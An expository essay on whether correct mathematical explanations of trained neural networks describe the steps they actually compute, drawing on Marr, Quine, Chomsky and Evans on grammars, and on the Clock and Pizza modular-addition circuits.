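# Does a correct mechanistic explanation of a neural network describe its method?

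## Two questions about a learned procedure: why it works and what steps it takes

Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their answers. Developers design the training process, which adjusts a network's numerical weights until its outputs are good, but they do not write the method those weights carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a network as having learned an algorithm that transforms its input through a series of steps, with different parts of the network responsible for different steps. Researchers who recover such an algorithm often explain it with mathematics that proves its answers are right. Whether the network performs the operations named in that mathematics is a separate question, as an ordinary computer program can illustrate.

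A program can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 in a loop. It starts with a total of 0, adds 1, then 2, and so on up to 100, and outputs 5,050. The formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers, n(n+1)/2, also gives 5,050 when n = 100. For n = 100, one proof of the formula pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes 50 pairs that each sum to 101. The formula proves that the program's output is correct, but the program doesn't multiply, halve or pair any numbers.

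If we pause the program after step 50, when the running total is 1,275, and add 1 to the total before resuming, the output rises by 1, to 5,051. Anyone who knows that the program keeps a running total could have predicted this, but the formula isn't enough to predict it because it contains no running total to change. A different program might evaluate the formula directly, by multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. The formula does list that program's steps, and adding 2 to the 10,100 before it is halved raises the output by 1.

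Mathematicians also often prove the formula by induction, which follows the loop. If the total after k additions is k(k+1)/2, then adding k+1 brings it to (k+1)(k+2)/2. This proof tracks the running total after each addition, which the pairing proof never does. Both proofs are correct, so a reader can't tell from their correctness which one resembles the program.

### What "explaining the algorithm" can mean

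An explanation of the program's algorithm could be any of three things. It could state the function the program computes, meaning which output goes with which input. For example, 100 gives 5,050 and 10 gives 55. It could be a why-explanation, an argument showing why the procedure gives the right answers, such as the pairing proof. The procedure need not contain the steps of that argument. Or it could be a step description, which lists in order the operations the system carries out, with the intermediate quantities it holds.

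Knowing what function a procedure computes tells us very little about the steps it takes. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky gives the example of quicksort and mergesort, which produce the same ordered list from the same input. Quicksort picks an item and separates the smaller items from the larger ones, while mergesort sorts short stretches and merges them.

The best-known scheme for separating such explanations, from the vision scientist David Marr's *Vision* (1982), uses "why" in a different sense. Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register performs addition because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles should change the total, and a refund should cancel a purchase. Together, these conditions single out addition. How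 the register adds, for instance by working from the rightmost digit and carrying, belongs to the algorithmic level, and the wires or cogs belong to the level of implementation. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, stress that this "why" concerns the environment that makes one function the appropriate one to compute. A why-explanation like the pairing proof instead starts with a given function and shows that a procedure computes it.

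Marr also knew from his own work that a theory of a task can be sound without determining the steps. In 1976 he and Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for stereo matching, which is pairing up the images from the two eyes to judge depth. Experiments on human perception then persuaded them that the brain does not use it, and in 1979 they proposed another algorithm, which had better evidence. Their theory of what stereo matching has to achieve, and why, stayed the same. Experimenters could tell the algorithms apart because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits.

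### Grain

A description can divide the same work into large or small steps, and this choice affects whether two procedures count as the same. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) discuss two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides and keeps the remainder. The other, closer to what Euclid wrote, repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Given 21 and 6, the dividing version finds the remainder 3, finds that 3 divides 6 exactly, and stops. The subtracting version goes from 21 through 15 and 9 to 3, then subtracts 3 from 6, and stops because both numbers are now 3.

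The two versions are essentially the same method if "find the remainder" counts as a single step, and most mathematicians call both Euclid's algorithm. But if each subtraction counts as a step, they differ, because only one of them produces 15 as an intermediate value.

Blass and colleagues argue that no precise, all-purpose definition of "the same algorithm" exists. One reason is that people have different purposes. A programmer short of memory cares about differences that a mathematician borrowing the idea for a proof can ignore. Another reason is that small changes add up. Quicksort splits a list around one item, and a common refinement uses the median of three items. Few people would call that a new algorithm, or object to using five. But if the number grows to include the whole list, finding the median is practically as hard as sorting, and the claim that this is still quicksort looks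 weak.

Choosing a grain is harder for neural networks, because nobody laid out their steps in advance. Sharkey and colleagues warn against relying on the obvious units, layers and neurons, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out that layer boundaries are also a problem, because a designer can often flatten a computation that spans several layers into fewer, or spread it over more. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that networks blur Marr's line between algorithm and implementation. The field has no agreed convention for choosing a grain, and according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), it does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Some published disagreements may be partly about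 grain. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion over whether networks share a method to comparisons that mix levels of abstraction.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one always interprets a network at a given scale of precision. Similarly, whether a network uses a certain method has no definite answer until someone specifies how finely to divide its computation into steps. The answer is then a matter of fact, such as whether the program holds a 15 at some point. Very coarse and very fine divisions are of little use. If the whole run counts as one step, every program that computes the same function has the same method. If every multiplication counts as a step, describing the method requires a complete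 record of the arithmetic, which is no easier to understand than the network.

### The parts of a network, and what an intervention is

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads a row of symbols such as words or digits. Its embedding is a table that replaces each symbol with a list of numbers. Attention then moves information between positions. For each position, the network computes how much weight to give to the others and adds in a blend of their contents weighted accordingly. A ReLU layer works on each position separately. Each of its neurons multiplies the incoming numbers by its own learned weights and adds up the results. It then applies the ReLU rule, which passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Finally, the network computes its logits, one score for each possible answer, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

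Even a small language model has many parts that might carry out a step. *MechRL* (2026), a paper on automating the search for the relevant parts, works with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads (separate units of attention) and twelve layers of neurons. These heads and layers all write to a shared stream of numbers that every later part reads, which makes roughly 32,000 connections.

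Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a ReLU network small enough to follow by hand. It has four inputs, A, B, C and D, each 0 or 1. The four neurons of its first layer compute ReLU(A − B), ReLU(B − A), ReLU(C − D) and ReLU(D − C). When A equals B, the first two neurons are both 0; when A and B differ, one of them is 1. The other two do the same for C and D. A second layer of four neurons and an output follow. The network checks whether A matches B, checks whether C matches D, and outputs yes if the two results agree. Geiger and colleagues show that this description fits the network at a level of detail where each pair of first-layer neurons represents one result. The four neurons of the second layer have no counterpart in the description.

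An intervention changes an internal quantity of a network while it runs, to see whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. In the simplest kind, the experimenter fixes the quantity at a chosen value, overriding whatever normally sets it. Adding 1 to the running total was an intervention, and the four-input network allows a similar one. With inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, both pairs match, the verdicts agree and the answer is yes. We can then force the first two neurons to 1 and 0, the values they would have had if B were 0, and leave everything else alone. According to the description, the first verdict should flip, the second should stay the same and the answer should become no, and all of this happens. Copying in values from another input this way is called activation patching, and some researchers have built formal tests on it.

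### Two kinds of faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways in which an explanation can be faithful to a network. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation gives the same outputs as the network on the inputs considered. Explanatory faithfulness means that its intermediate steps also match the network's. Other researchers use the term mechanistic faithfulness. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, credits this problem to a discussion by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. "Mechanistic" is the safer word, because a proof that the network's answers are right can explain well why they are right without matching any of the network's steps.

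The four-input network shows the difference. Suppose someone proposes that it compares A with C, compares B with D, and then checks whether the two results match. This procedure gives the right answer on all sixteen possible inputs, because either way of pairing the inputs checks whether the number of 1s is even. But the network does not follow these steps. The inputs 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0 both leave all four first-layer neurons at zero, although A and C differ in the first case and agree in the second. The rest of the network works from those four neurons, so it cannot recover the comparison of A with C. The point about even numbers correctly explains why both pairings work, but it does not show which one the network uses.

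On Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stronger notion, an explanation is faithful to a network, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the values it assigns at each layer closely match the network's actual activations there. Gauderis and colleagues point out that faithfulness in this sense comes in degrees and depends on the inputs. Behavioural faithfulness also depends on the inputs. The loop and the formula agree on every positive whole number, but given −3, a loop that counts up from 1 has nothing to add and returns 0, while the formula gives 3. The main practical reason to care about the steps is that a wrong account of them can predict the network's behaviour well on familiar inputs and then mislead about unfamiliar ones.

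Matching values may not be enough either. A program could show a running total on the screen while it computes its answer from the formula. A description in terms of the running total would match a quantity the program holds at every step. But adding 1 to the displayed total would leave the answer at 5,050, because nothing depends on the display. Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to have this in mind when they later ask that the explanation's causal structure be faithful to the network's at each stage. Interventions are the natural way to check that.

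Calling an explanation "faithful" establishes less than it seems to. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that many definitions are in use and that they are not equivalent. In *MechRL*, a circuit (a subset of the network's parts and connections) is faithful if patching away the rest of the model barely changes the model's prediction. This test intervenes on the network but compares only final predictions, so it can identify parts that suffice for a behaviour without showing what those parts compute. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the more general point that judging faithfulness by matching outputs rates two mechanisms as equally faithful if they always give the same output in tests.

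A longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an argument for optimism. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that the network uses those activations, it would be close to a miracle if the explanation were wrong about the mechanism. The argument seems reasonable, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak to support the conclusion. It also assumes success at every layer, which a researcher has not shown if all they have is a proof that the answers are right and outputs that agree with the proof. When does a correct why-explanation also give the steps, and what evidence would show that it does? The philosopher W. V. Quine asked much the same about speakers and the grammars that linguists write for them.

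## Rules that fit behaviour and rules that produce it: the dispute over grammars

In linguistics, a grammar is a finite set of rules that determines which strings of words are sentences of a language. Since the 1950s, Noam Chomsky and linguists in his tradition have written grammars as theories of something in the speaker's mind. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, asked what could make one of two grammars the speaker's own if both pick out exactly the same sentences.

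### Fitting and guiding

Quine imagines two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammars. One uses an old-fashioned grammar that draws on the Latin grammarians, and the other uses a streamlined system by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. Quine stipulates that the two grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they determine the same infinite set of well-formed sentences, though he admits that the real ones differ at some points. The boys from both schools end up sounding alike.

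In Quine's terms, behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule truly describes it, so the behaviour of all the boys fits both grammars. A rule guides behaviour only if it helps cause it, and Quine sets the strict condition that the speaker must know the rule and be able to state it. By this standard, each grammar guides only half of the boys. The behaviour of native English speakers also fits both grammars, but neither grammar guides them, apart from the few bits they remember from school.

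We can learn little about what causes a behaviour from the fact that a rule fits it. The law of falling bodies fits the motion of a stone, but the stone does not apply the law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner. Equations describe how she keeps her balance, but she does not need to know them.

Quine criticizes a position between fitting and guiding, which he attributes to Chomsky. On this view, native speakers follow one particular grammar although they can't state it, and an extensionally equivalent grammar, one that generates the same sentences, would be wrong about them. The linguist then has to recover more than the right set of sentences. Grammars also assign each sentence a tree, which shows how its words group into phrases and its phrases into larger ones. Grammarians had used trees, each in their own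 way, as a means of specifying the sentences, but Chomsky's followers held that a grammar could get the trees right or wrong too.

Quine agrees that speakers must have some unconscious habit of building sentences by applying the same operations repeatedly, since nobody could learn an infinite repertoire one sentence at a time. But he finds it unclear what it means to say that this habit favours one set of rules over another that yields the same sentences. A defender could reply that any alternative grammar would be hopelessly complicated, so there is no real choice to make. Quine answers that linguists could then go on picking the simplest grammar that yields the right sentences, and the doctrine of unconscious rules would add nothing to their task. The doctrine has content only where two manageable grammars yield the same sentences. He suspects that such pairs exist, because mathematicians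 find different sets of axioms for the same theory.

Quine reduces the problem to a sentence with three parts, A, B and C. One grammar groups A with B, and the other groups B with C. In "Ann saw Bob" (not his example), the first would give "Ann saw" and "Bob", and the second "Ann" and "saw Bob". Quine argues that asking English speakers which division is right doesn't help, because we don't yet understand our own question. We want a test for what counts as a real constituent, and speakers can't give us one.

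Quine thinks speakers' willingness to accept some transformations or inferences and not others might do better. Linguists use evidence like this. English speakers accept "Ann saw Bob, and Carol did too", where "did" stands in for "saw Bob", which favours the second division. But they also accept "Ann saw, and Carol heard, Bob", where "Ann saw" looks like a unit. So someone still has to say how the evidence bears on the question, which is roughly what Quine was asking for.

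Rules for new sentences are often easier to state in terms of trees already built than in terms of strings of words. Quine calls this a strong argument for putting trees in a grammar, but the argument holds whether or not speakers tacitly prefer one grammar to another, so it doesn't show that they do.

### Chomsky's reply

Chomsky rejected the comparison with falling bodies. *Linguistic Explanation and 'Psychological Reality'* (Slezak, 2007), which defends him against a long line of critics, cites his 1975 complaint about a "singularly misleading analogy" between rules of grammar and laws of physics. His point seems to be that a speaker, unlike a stone, has an internal organisation that produces her behaviour, and that a grammar is an abstract hypothesis about that organisation. On this view, her knowledge of the language consists in having the rules, not in consulting them as a text or knowing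 them as facts about her language. Chomsky was willing to replace "know" with an invented word, "cognize", because "know" had misleading connotations.

Chomsky also denied that grammars should be compared by their sentences. In *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, Chomsky (2007) distinguishes the strings that a grammar "weakly generates" from the structured expressions that it "strongly generates". He argues that only the structures matter for human language, because they connect with thought and with the systems for speaking and hearing. He doubts that a language even has a definite set of strings, since people often understand and appropriately use sentences that are deviant in some way.

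Quine had partly conceded this last point. He described grammarians as rounding off their data, for instance by counting "This stone is thinking about Vienna" as grammatical although an informant might find it bizarre. But the appeal to structures leaves unanswered his main question of what shows that one of two grammars is right when they assign different trees.

On Chomsky's view, any kind of evidence could help decide between grammars. Besides speakers' judgements, he lists language acquisition, aphasia (the loss of language through brain damage), neuroscience and biochemistry. Choosing between grammars would then be like choosing between any other theories that agree on the observations so far.

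Chomsky does not give all evidence equal weight, though. In the 1960s psychologists played listeners a click during a recorded sentence, and the listeners tended to report it as closer to a major phrase boundary than it was. According to *Chomsky 1992 (part 2)*, an online commentary on his later work, when a finding links a grammatical category to some lower-level measurement, he takes it as a sign that the experiment worked rather than as support for the category. His reason is that theories of grammar are much better developed than theories of the brain. That may be a sensible ranking of the theories, but if an experiment is judged by whether it agrees with the grammar, it can't do much to decide between two grammars.

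The philosopher John Searle made a related point in 1980, in a passage that Slezak quotes, arguing that rules can describe and predict what someone does without playing any part in producing it, so we need independent reason to think that they function causally. Chomsky wrote in the same year that a grammar states "abstract conditions that unknown mechanisms must meet", and that proposing actual mechanisms would be pointless while so little was known about the brain. He and Jerrold Katz had already replied to a similar objection in *What the linguist is talking about* (1974), where they thought it at best an open question whether more than terminology was at stake. But if two grammars could both describe a speaker while only one matched the causes of her speech, the disagreement would be about more than words. Neither side had said what it would take for a grammar to match those causes.

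### Evans's language of a hundred sentences

Evans (1981), in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, used an imaginary language of 100 sentences to make a proposal about theories of meaning. Each sentence is one of ten predicates (F, G, H and so on) followed by one of ten names (a, b, c and so on). "Fa" means that John is bald, "Fb" that Harry is bald, and "Ga" that John is happy.

One theory of this language is a list of 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another theory is compositional, with an axiom for each word. For example, one axiom is that "a" refers to John, and another is that "F" applies to whatever is bald. A further axiom is that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to the thing its name refers to. Together these three axioms entail that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. The two theories give the same meanings for all 100 sentences,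 so in Quine's sense both fit any competent speaker.

Evans did not think that speakers believe the compositional axioms. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains why with the example of poison. Someone who believes that a substance is poisonous may avoid it, keep her family away from it, or take small daily doses to build up immunity. A belief can serve any number of projects, whereas whatever lies behind a speaker's grasp of "a" only helps her understand sentences containing "a". Evans therefore treated tacit knowledge as a set of dispositions, by which he meant underlying states that cause the behaviour, not just patterns in it.

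On this reading, the speaker has 100 separate states according to the list, one for each sentence, but 20 according to the compositional theory, one for each word. Under the compositional theory, understanding any sentence involves two of the 20 states, and each state is involved in understanding ten sentences.

These claims lead to different predictions about how speakers learn and lose the language. A speaker with 20 states who has learned the words from other sentences, such as "Fb" and "Ga", should understand "Fa" the first time she hears it. A speaker with 100 states has to learn "Fa" separately. If an injury destroys the 20-state speaker's state for "a", she loses all ten sentences containing "a" at once, and if it destroys her states for both "a" and "F", she loses nineteen. A speaker with 100 states could lose "Fa" and keep the other 99 sentences. Evans thought a satisfactory neurophysiological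 account of the speaker would be decisive. Wright replies that the patterns of learning and loss come first, because they would determine which neurophysiological account we accept.

This largely meets Quine's demand that the claim of implicit guidance connect with dispositions beyond judging sentences. Evans found such dispositions in how speakers acquire and lose abilities. The speaker doesn't have to be able to state any rule.

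Martin Davies developed the proposal in a 1987 paper in *Mind*, and Heal (1994) called his version the best account then available. His version requires the causal structure behind a speaker's abilities to mirror the structure of the theory's derivations. If the theory derives several meanings from one axiom, a single state must help to explain all the corresponding abilities.

Davies also saw that patterns of loss can mislead, as *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) recounts. Imagine a speaker who stores the meanings of whole sentences in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, with nutrients supplied along the rows and columns. If the supply to one row fails, she loses all ten sentences containing "a", just as the compositional theory predicts, although she has only a list. Davies's diagnosis was that the nutrient supply is not sensitive to the information in the cells. He therefore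 added a test of how speakers revise what they know. If she discovers that "a" refers to Harry and not to John, she needs to make ten changes, while a compositional speaker needs to make only one.

Revision can also distinguish the compositional theory, which has 21 axioms, from a close relative with 20. The shorter theory has no general axiom for combining words. Instead, each predicate's axiom covers how that predicate combines with names. For example, "F" followed by a name is true if and only if the bearer of that name is bald. Losing a word has the same effect on either theory. But if speakers began to combine names and predicates in a new way, the longer theory would need one revision and the shorter theory would need ten.

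*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why someone couldn't invent another nutrient story to explain revision, such as a blind mechanism that copies each change along a row. Such a mechanism is hard to rule out in general. But to update "Fa" and "Ga" correctly, it would have to change the person each sentence is about without changing baldness or happiness. A memory that can do this handles names and predicates separately, so it is no longer clear that its owner has only a list.

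Wright also objects that Evans describes only 20 states for the compositional theory's 21 axioms, because the axiom for combining words has no state of its own. Evans builds it into the others. On his account, to understand "a" is to be disposed to judge sentences containing it correctly, given that one understands the predicate. Wright argues that this is circular, since understanding a predicate depends in the same way on understanding names. He allows that our ordinary idea of understanding a word has the same feature, but he expects anyone describing a disposition to specify independently what it is a disposition to do.

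Wright's more serious objection is that the evidence about learning and loss doesn't require axioms about meaning. We could keep the list and add a hypothesis that a single physical state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains "a". The amended list predicts the same patterns without mentioning what "a" refers to, but it gives up the claim that the speaker has 100 separate states. The objection therefore leaves Evans's causal claim intact. It casts doubt on whether the evidence shows that the states carry the information that "a" refers to John, or that "F" applies to bald things.

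Wright prefers to compare language to the navigation of homing pigeons. A theorist could first devise a program that uses what a pigeon can sense to work out which way it should fly. Scientists could then investigate whether real pigeons embody that program. The same would go for a theory of meaning and its speakers, and neither a pigeon's nor a speaker's internal states would have to match the axioms one to one. This avoids the problem with the twenty-first axiom. However, the looser the match, the harder it is to say why a speaker embodies the compositional theory rather than the list, and Wright admits that the notion of embodying information urgently needs clarification.

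### Two other ways to draw the line

Marr counted Chomsky's grammar as a theory at what he called the computational level. It specifies the structure of a sentence but leaves open how a listener finds that structure. Chomsky similarly spoke of abstract conditions on unknown mechanisms.

Marr's scheme also shows that Quine and Chomsky disagreed, without quite saying so, about what a grammar outputs. If it outputs whether a string is a sentence, the two divisions of "Ann saw Bob" are different routes to the same output. If it outputs the tree, the two grammars compute different functions, so they already differ at the computational level.

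Evans's compositional theory fits Marr's levels awkwardly. It pairs sentences with meanings and also includes a claim about the states that a speaker draws on, but it gives no algorithm. The theory would be equally true of a listener whether she looked up the name or the predicate first.

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn set a stricter standard in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. Only strong equivalence would make a model a correct step description of a person, rather than just a source of correct answers. To decide how finely to compare algorithms, Pylyshyn asked which operations the system itself performs as single steps. He called these operations, together with the system's other built-in resources, its functional architecture. He argued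 that an operation can't belong to the architecture if it changes in a rational way when people's beliefs or goals change.

He also relied on timing. If people solve problems the way a model does, they should take longer on the problems for which the model needs more steps. In Evans's language, a compositional speaker who finds one name hard to recall should be slow to understand all ten sentences containing it, while a speaker who relies on a list might be slow on only one of them.

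Strong equivalence in Pylyshyn's sense requires more than Chomsky's strong generation. Two listeners might assign the same tree to every sentence, with one building it from the words upwards and the other from the whole sentence downwards. The same grammar would correctly describe both listeners' trees, but their algorithms would differ. Linguists could therefore settle which trees are right without knowing what steps a listener takes to find them.

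### What remains disputed

The philosopher Michael Devitt revived much of Quine's case in *Ignorance of Language* (2006). As Slezak reports it, Devitt holds that linguistics is not part of psychology. Its subject is the sentences that speakers produce, and we can infer from a grammar only that something in the speaker respects its rules. To find out which rules she uses to process sentences, we would need psychological evidence that Devitt thinks we lack. The rules of a grammar may even be the wrong kind for processing sentences. He distinguishes rules that a system represents and applies from rules that it embodies without representing them, and both from merely behaving as if the rules were in force.

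Slezak thinks Devitt's distinction restates Chomsky's own distinction between competence, which is what a speaker knows, and performance, which is how she uses it. He can't see what sort of system would behave as if it had certain rules without embodying them, except perhaps a remotely controlled robot. But Evans's speaker with 100 separate states seems to be such a system, because she behaves exactly as if she used the compositional rules but has no state that corresponds to "a". So Devitt's distinction is real, even if Slezak is right that Devitt and Chomsky agree about how little anyone knows of the mechanisms. Devitt (2023) was still replying to critics in *Linguistic Luck*, where he accused them of misrepresenting his methods.

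The dispute arises partly because the parties disagree about what linguistics studies. Stainton (2014), in *Philosophy of Linguistics*, places Quine and, roughly, Devitt among those who take languages to be physical things such as utterances, and Chomsky among those who take them to be mental. A third group, the Platonists, take them to be abstract objects, like numbers. For Platonists, the question of which of two equivalent grammars a speaker uses falls outside linguistics. Stainton himself thinks languages have physical, mental, abstract and social aspects, and he would in principle admit evidence from every domain.

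Philosophers also disagree about whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that it isn't knowledge of any kind, because speakers need not grasp the concepts in the theory and the tacit states give them no reasons for anything. This matters to philosophers who want to explain linguistic competence as knowledge, but less to anyone who wants to know which rules are at work, since Evans's predictions about learning and loss stay the same whatever we call the states.

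Philosophers dispute whether Chomsky answered Quine. According to King (2019), in *Quine and Chomsky*, the general consensus is that he did. King argues that he did not, and that Devitt's approach can accept Quine's criticisms without devastating generative grammar. The answer depends on how we interpret Quine's challenge. If he meant that no evidence could favour one of two extensionally equivalent theories over the other, Evans's small language is a counterexample. But Quine said that he could imagine being convinced, given clear criteria, and his paper reads more like a complaint that nobody had supplied them. For natural languages, that complaint remained reasonable long afterwards. Wright observed in 1986 that the philosophers constructing theories of meaning for parts of English had generally used no data on how speakers acquire or lose the language.

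## Modular addition: one trigonometric explanation, two procedures

The philosophers who argued about grammars had little evidence of what goes on inside a speaker, but researchers who study a small neural network can read every weight, record every intermediate number, and damage any part to see which abilities the network loses. They have done this most thoroughly for networks trained on modular addition, which works like addition on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because the count starts again after 12. Addition modulo p uses the numbers from 0 to p − 1 and subtracts p from any sum of p or more. (A clock shows 12 instead of 0.) With p = 113, 55 + 71 = 126, so the answer is 126 − 113 = 13.

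In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with p = 113. Their main network had one layer, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. It received the numbers as bare symbols, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. The network soon answered the training pairs perfectly but failed on the others, as one would expect if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer the unseen pairs almost perfectly too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. A memorised table has no entries for unseen pairs, so by then the network must have had a general method.

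### Numbers as angles

According to Nanda and colleagues, the method starts by placing the numbers on a circle. The embedding represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point at angle wa. Here w is 360° × k/113, where the whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers wind around the circle before they return to the start.

The network then combines the two inputs, using the school identities for the sum of two angles:

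cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

A further identity turns these two values into a score for each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The network does all this at several frequencies at once and adds up the scores for each c. The totals are its logits.

The correct answer scores highest because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Since 113 is prime, that happens only if c is the correct sum. One frequency would therefore be enough in exact arithmetic, but the lead would be tiny. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112 and a complete turn is 113. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The main network used five frequencies. If they all had equal weight, an answer that is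 off by 8 would total about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct one.

This is a why-explanation for any network whose logits are sums of cos(w(a + b − c)) over suitable frequencies w. The account is also a step description, because it includes the claim that the network multiplies cosines and sines of one input by those of the other, and that claim needs different evidence from the why-explanation.

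### What the evidence covered

Nanda and colleagues first looked for repeating patterns. The embedding had sizeable components at only six of the 56 distinct frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). This would be hard to explain unless the network placed its numbers on circles, so it supports the first step.

They then fitted a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) terms to the logits, and it accounted for 95% of their variance. Replacing the real logits with the fitted ones even reduced the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. This is good evidence for the why-explanation but little evidence about the steps, since it concerns only the final output.

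The researchers next tested the ReLU neurons, one stage earlier in the network. The final weights use only ten combinations of the neurons' outputs, two for each frequency. Each combination closely matched a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), which explained 93% to 98% of its variance. When the researchers kept only these ten combinations, the loss halved. When they removed the ten and kept the rest, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. The network therefore contains these quantities and its answers depend on them, so the interventions confirm the scoring step.

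The remaining question is how the network computes cos(w(a + b)). Nanda and colleagues broke each combination down into products of the inputs' sines and cosines. At frequency 14, for example, one combination came to 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), plus smaller terms. This breakdown doesn't show that the network multiplied sines and cosines. Because cos(w(a + b)) equals cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), any quantity proportional to it breaks down into those two products, however it was computed. Similarly, a program's output of 5,050 equals 50 × 101 whether or not the program multiplied those numbers to get it.

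The attention heads provide better evidence for multiplication. A head multiplies the content at each position by a weight, and both can depend on the inputs. In two of the four heads, the weight and the content varied at the same frequency (35 in one head and 52 in the other), so their output contained the kind of products used in the identities. Replacing the function that sets attention weights, which is normally curved, with a straight line slightly improved the network. This suggests that the curve, which could have interfered with the multiplication, was unimportant.

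The other two heads carried nearly the same content as each other, with weights that added up to one. The products therefore cancelled, and the pair passed on roughly the sum of the two inputs' sines and cosines at all five frequencies. On these figures, nothing before the ReLU layer multiplies the inputs at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, so the ReLU layer has to produce cos(w(a + b)) from a sum at those frequencies.

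Nanda and colleagues found 433 neurons in that layer whose activations closely fit a formula made of products of two sines or cosines at a single frequency. Replacing those activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%. The formula describes the neurons' outputs but doesn't explain how a ReLU neuron, which can only add up weighted inputs and set negative totals to zero, produces them.

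The paper also claims that every network that generalised correctly and was trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) used some variation of this method. The checks reported across all those networks covered only the embedding, the combinations read from the neurons, and the logits. A network that reached cos(w(a + b)) without multiplying could pass these checks.

### A second procedure

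Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that do this. They compared two one-layer transformers with p = 59. Model B was a standard transformer. Model A had constant attention, so each position received the same blend of the two numbers whatever they were, and its attention had no varying weights to multiply by. Both networks learned the task and placed their numbers on circles.

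Zhong and colleagues called the procedure described by Nanda and colleagues the Clock. It adds the two inputs' angles by multiplying coordinates. Their alternative, the Pizza, averages the inputs' two points on the circle, which gives a point inside the circle. This point lies at half the summed angle, or directly opposite, so doubling its angle gives the position of the answer. A combination of several absolute values approximately doubles the angle. Apart from weighted sums, this requires only the absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

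On a 12-hour clock each hour takes up 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. In coordinates, 10 is (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is (0, 1), and the identities give (0.87, 0.5), which is on the circle at 30°. The Pizza averages the coordinates to get (0.25, 0.07), which is at 15° and only 0.26 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 30° again, with about a quarter of the signal.

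| Sum | Clock: angle of result | Clock: length | Pizza: angle of average | Pizza: length | Pizza: doubled angle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 30° | 1 | 195° | 0.97 | 30° | 1 (both) |
| 10 + 3 | 30° | 1 | 15° | 0.26 | 30° | 1 (both) |
| 9 + 3 | 0° | 1 | none | 0 | none | 12 (Clock only) |

The sums 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 have the same answer, but their averages point in opposite directions. All pairs with the same answer have averages on one line through the centre, and the region nearest to that line forms two opposite slices, hence the name. Doubling the angle makes the two slices coincide.

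For 9 + 3, the two points lie at opposite ends of a diameter, so their average is the centre of the circle, which has no angle. The pairs 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 also average to the centre, so the average alone cannot distinguish these sums, even though their answers are 8 and 10.

The logits of the two procedures differ by one factor. On a single circle, the Clock gives each answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), and the Pizza gives it |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)). The extra factor is the length of the average, which is 0.26 for 10 + 3. It is the same for every c, so it can't change which answer scores highest unless it is zero. The trigonometric argument therefore explains why both procedures succeed, except on the Pizza's opposite pairs, but only the Clock carries out the multiplications in the identities.

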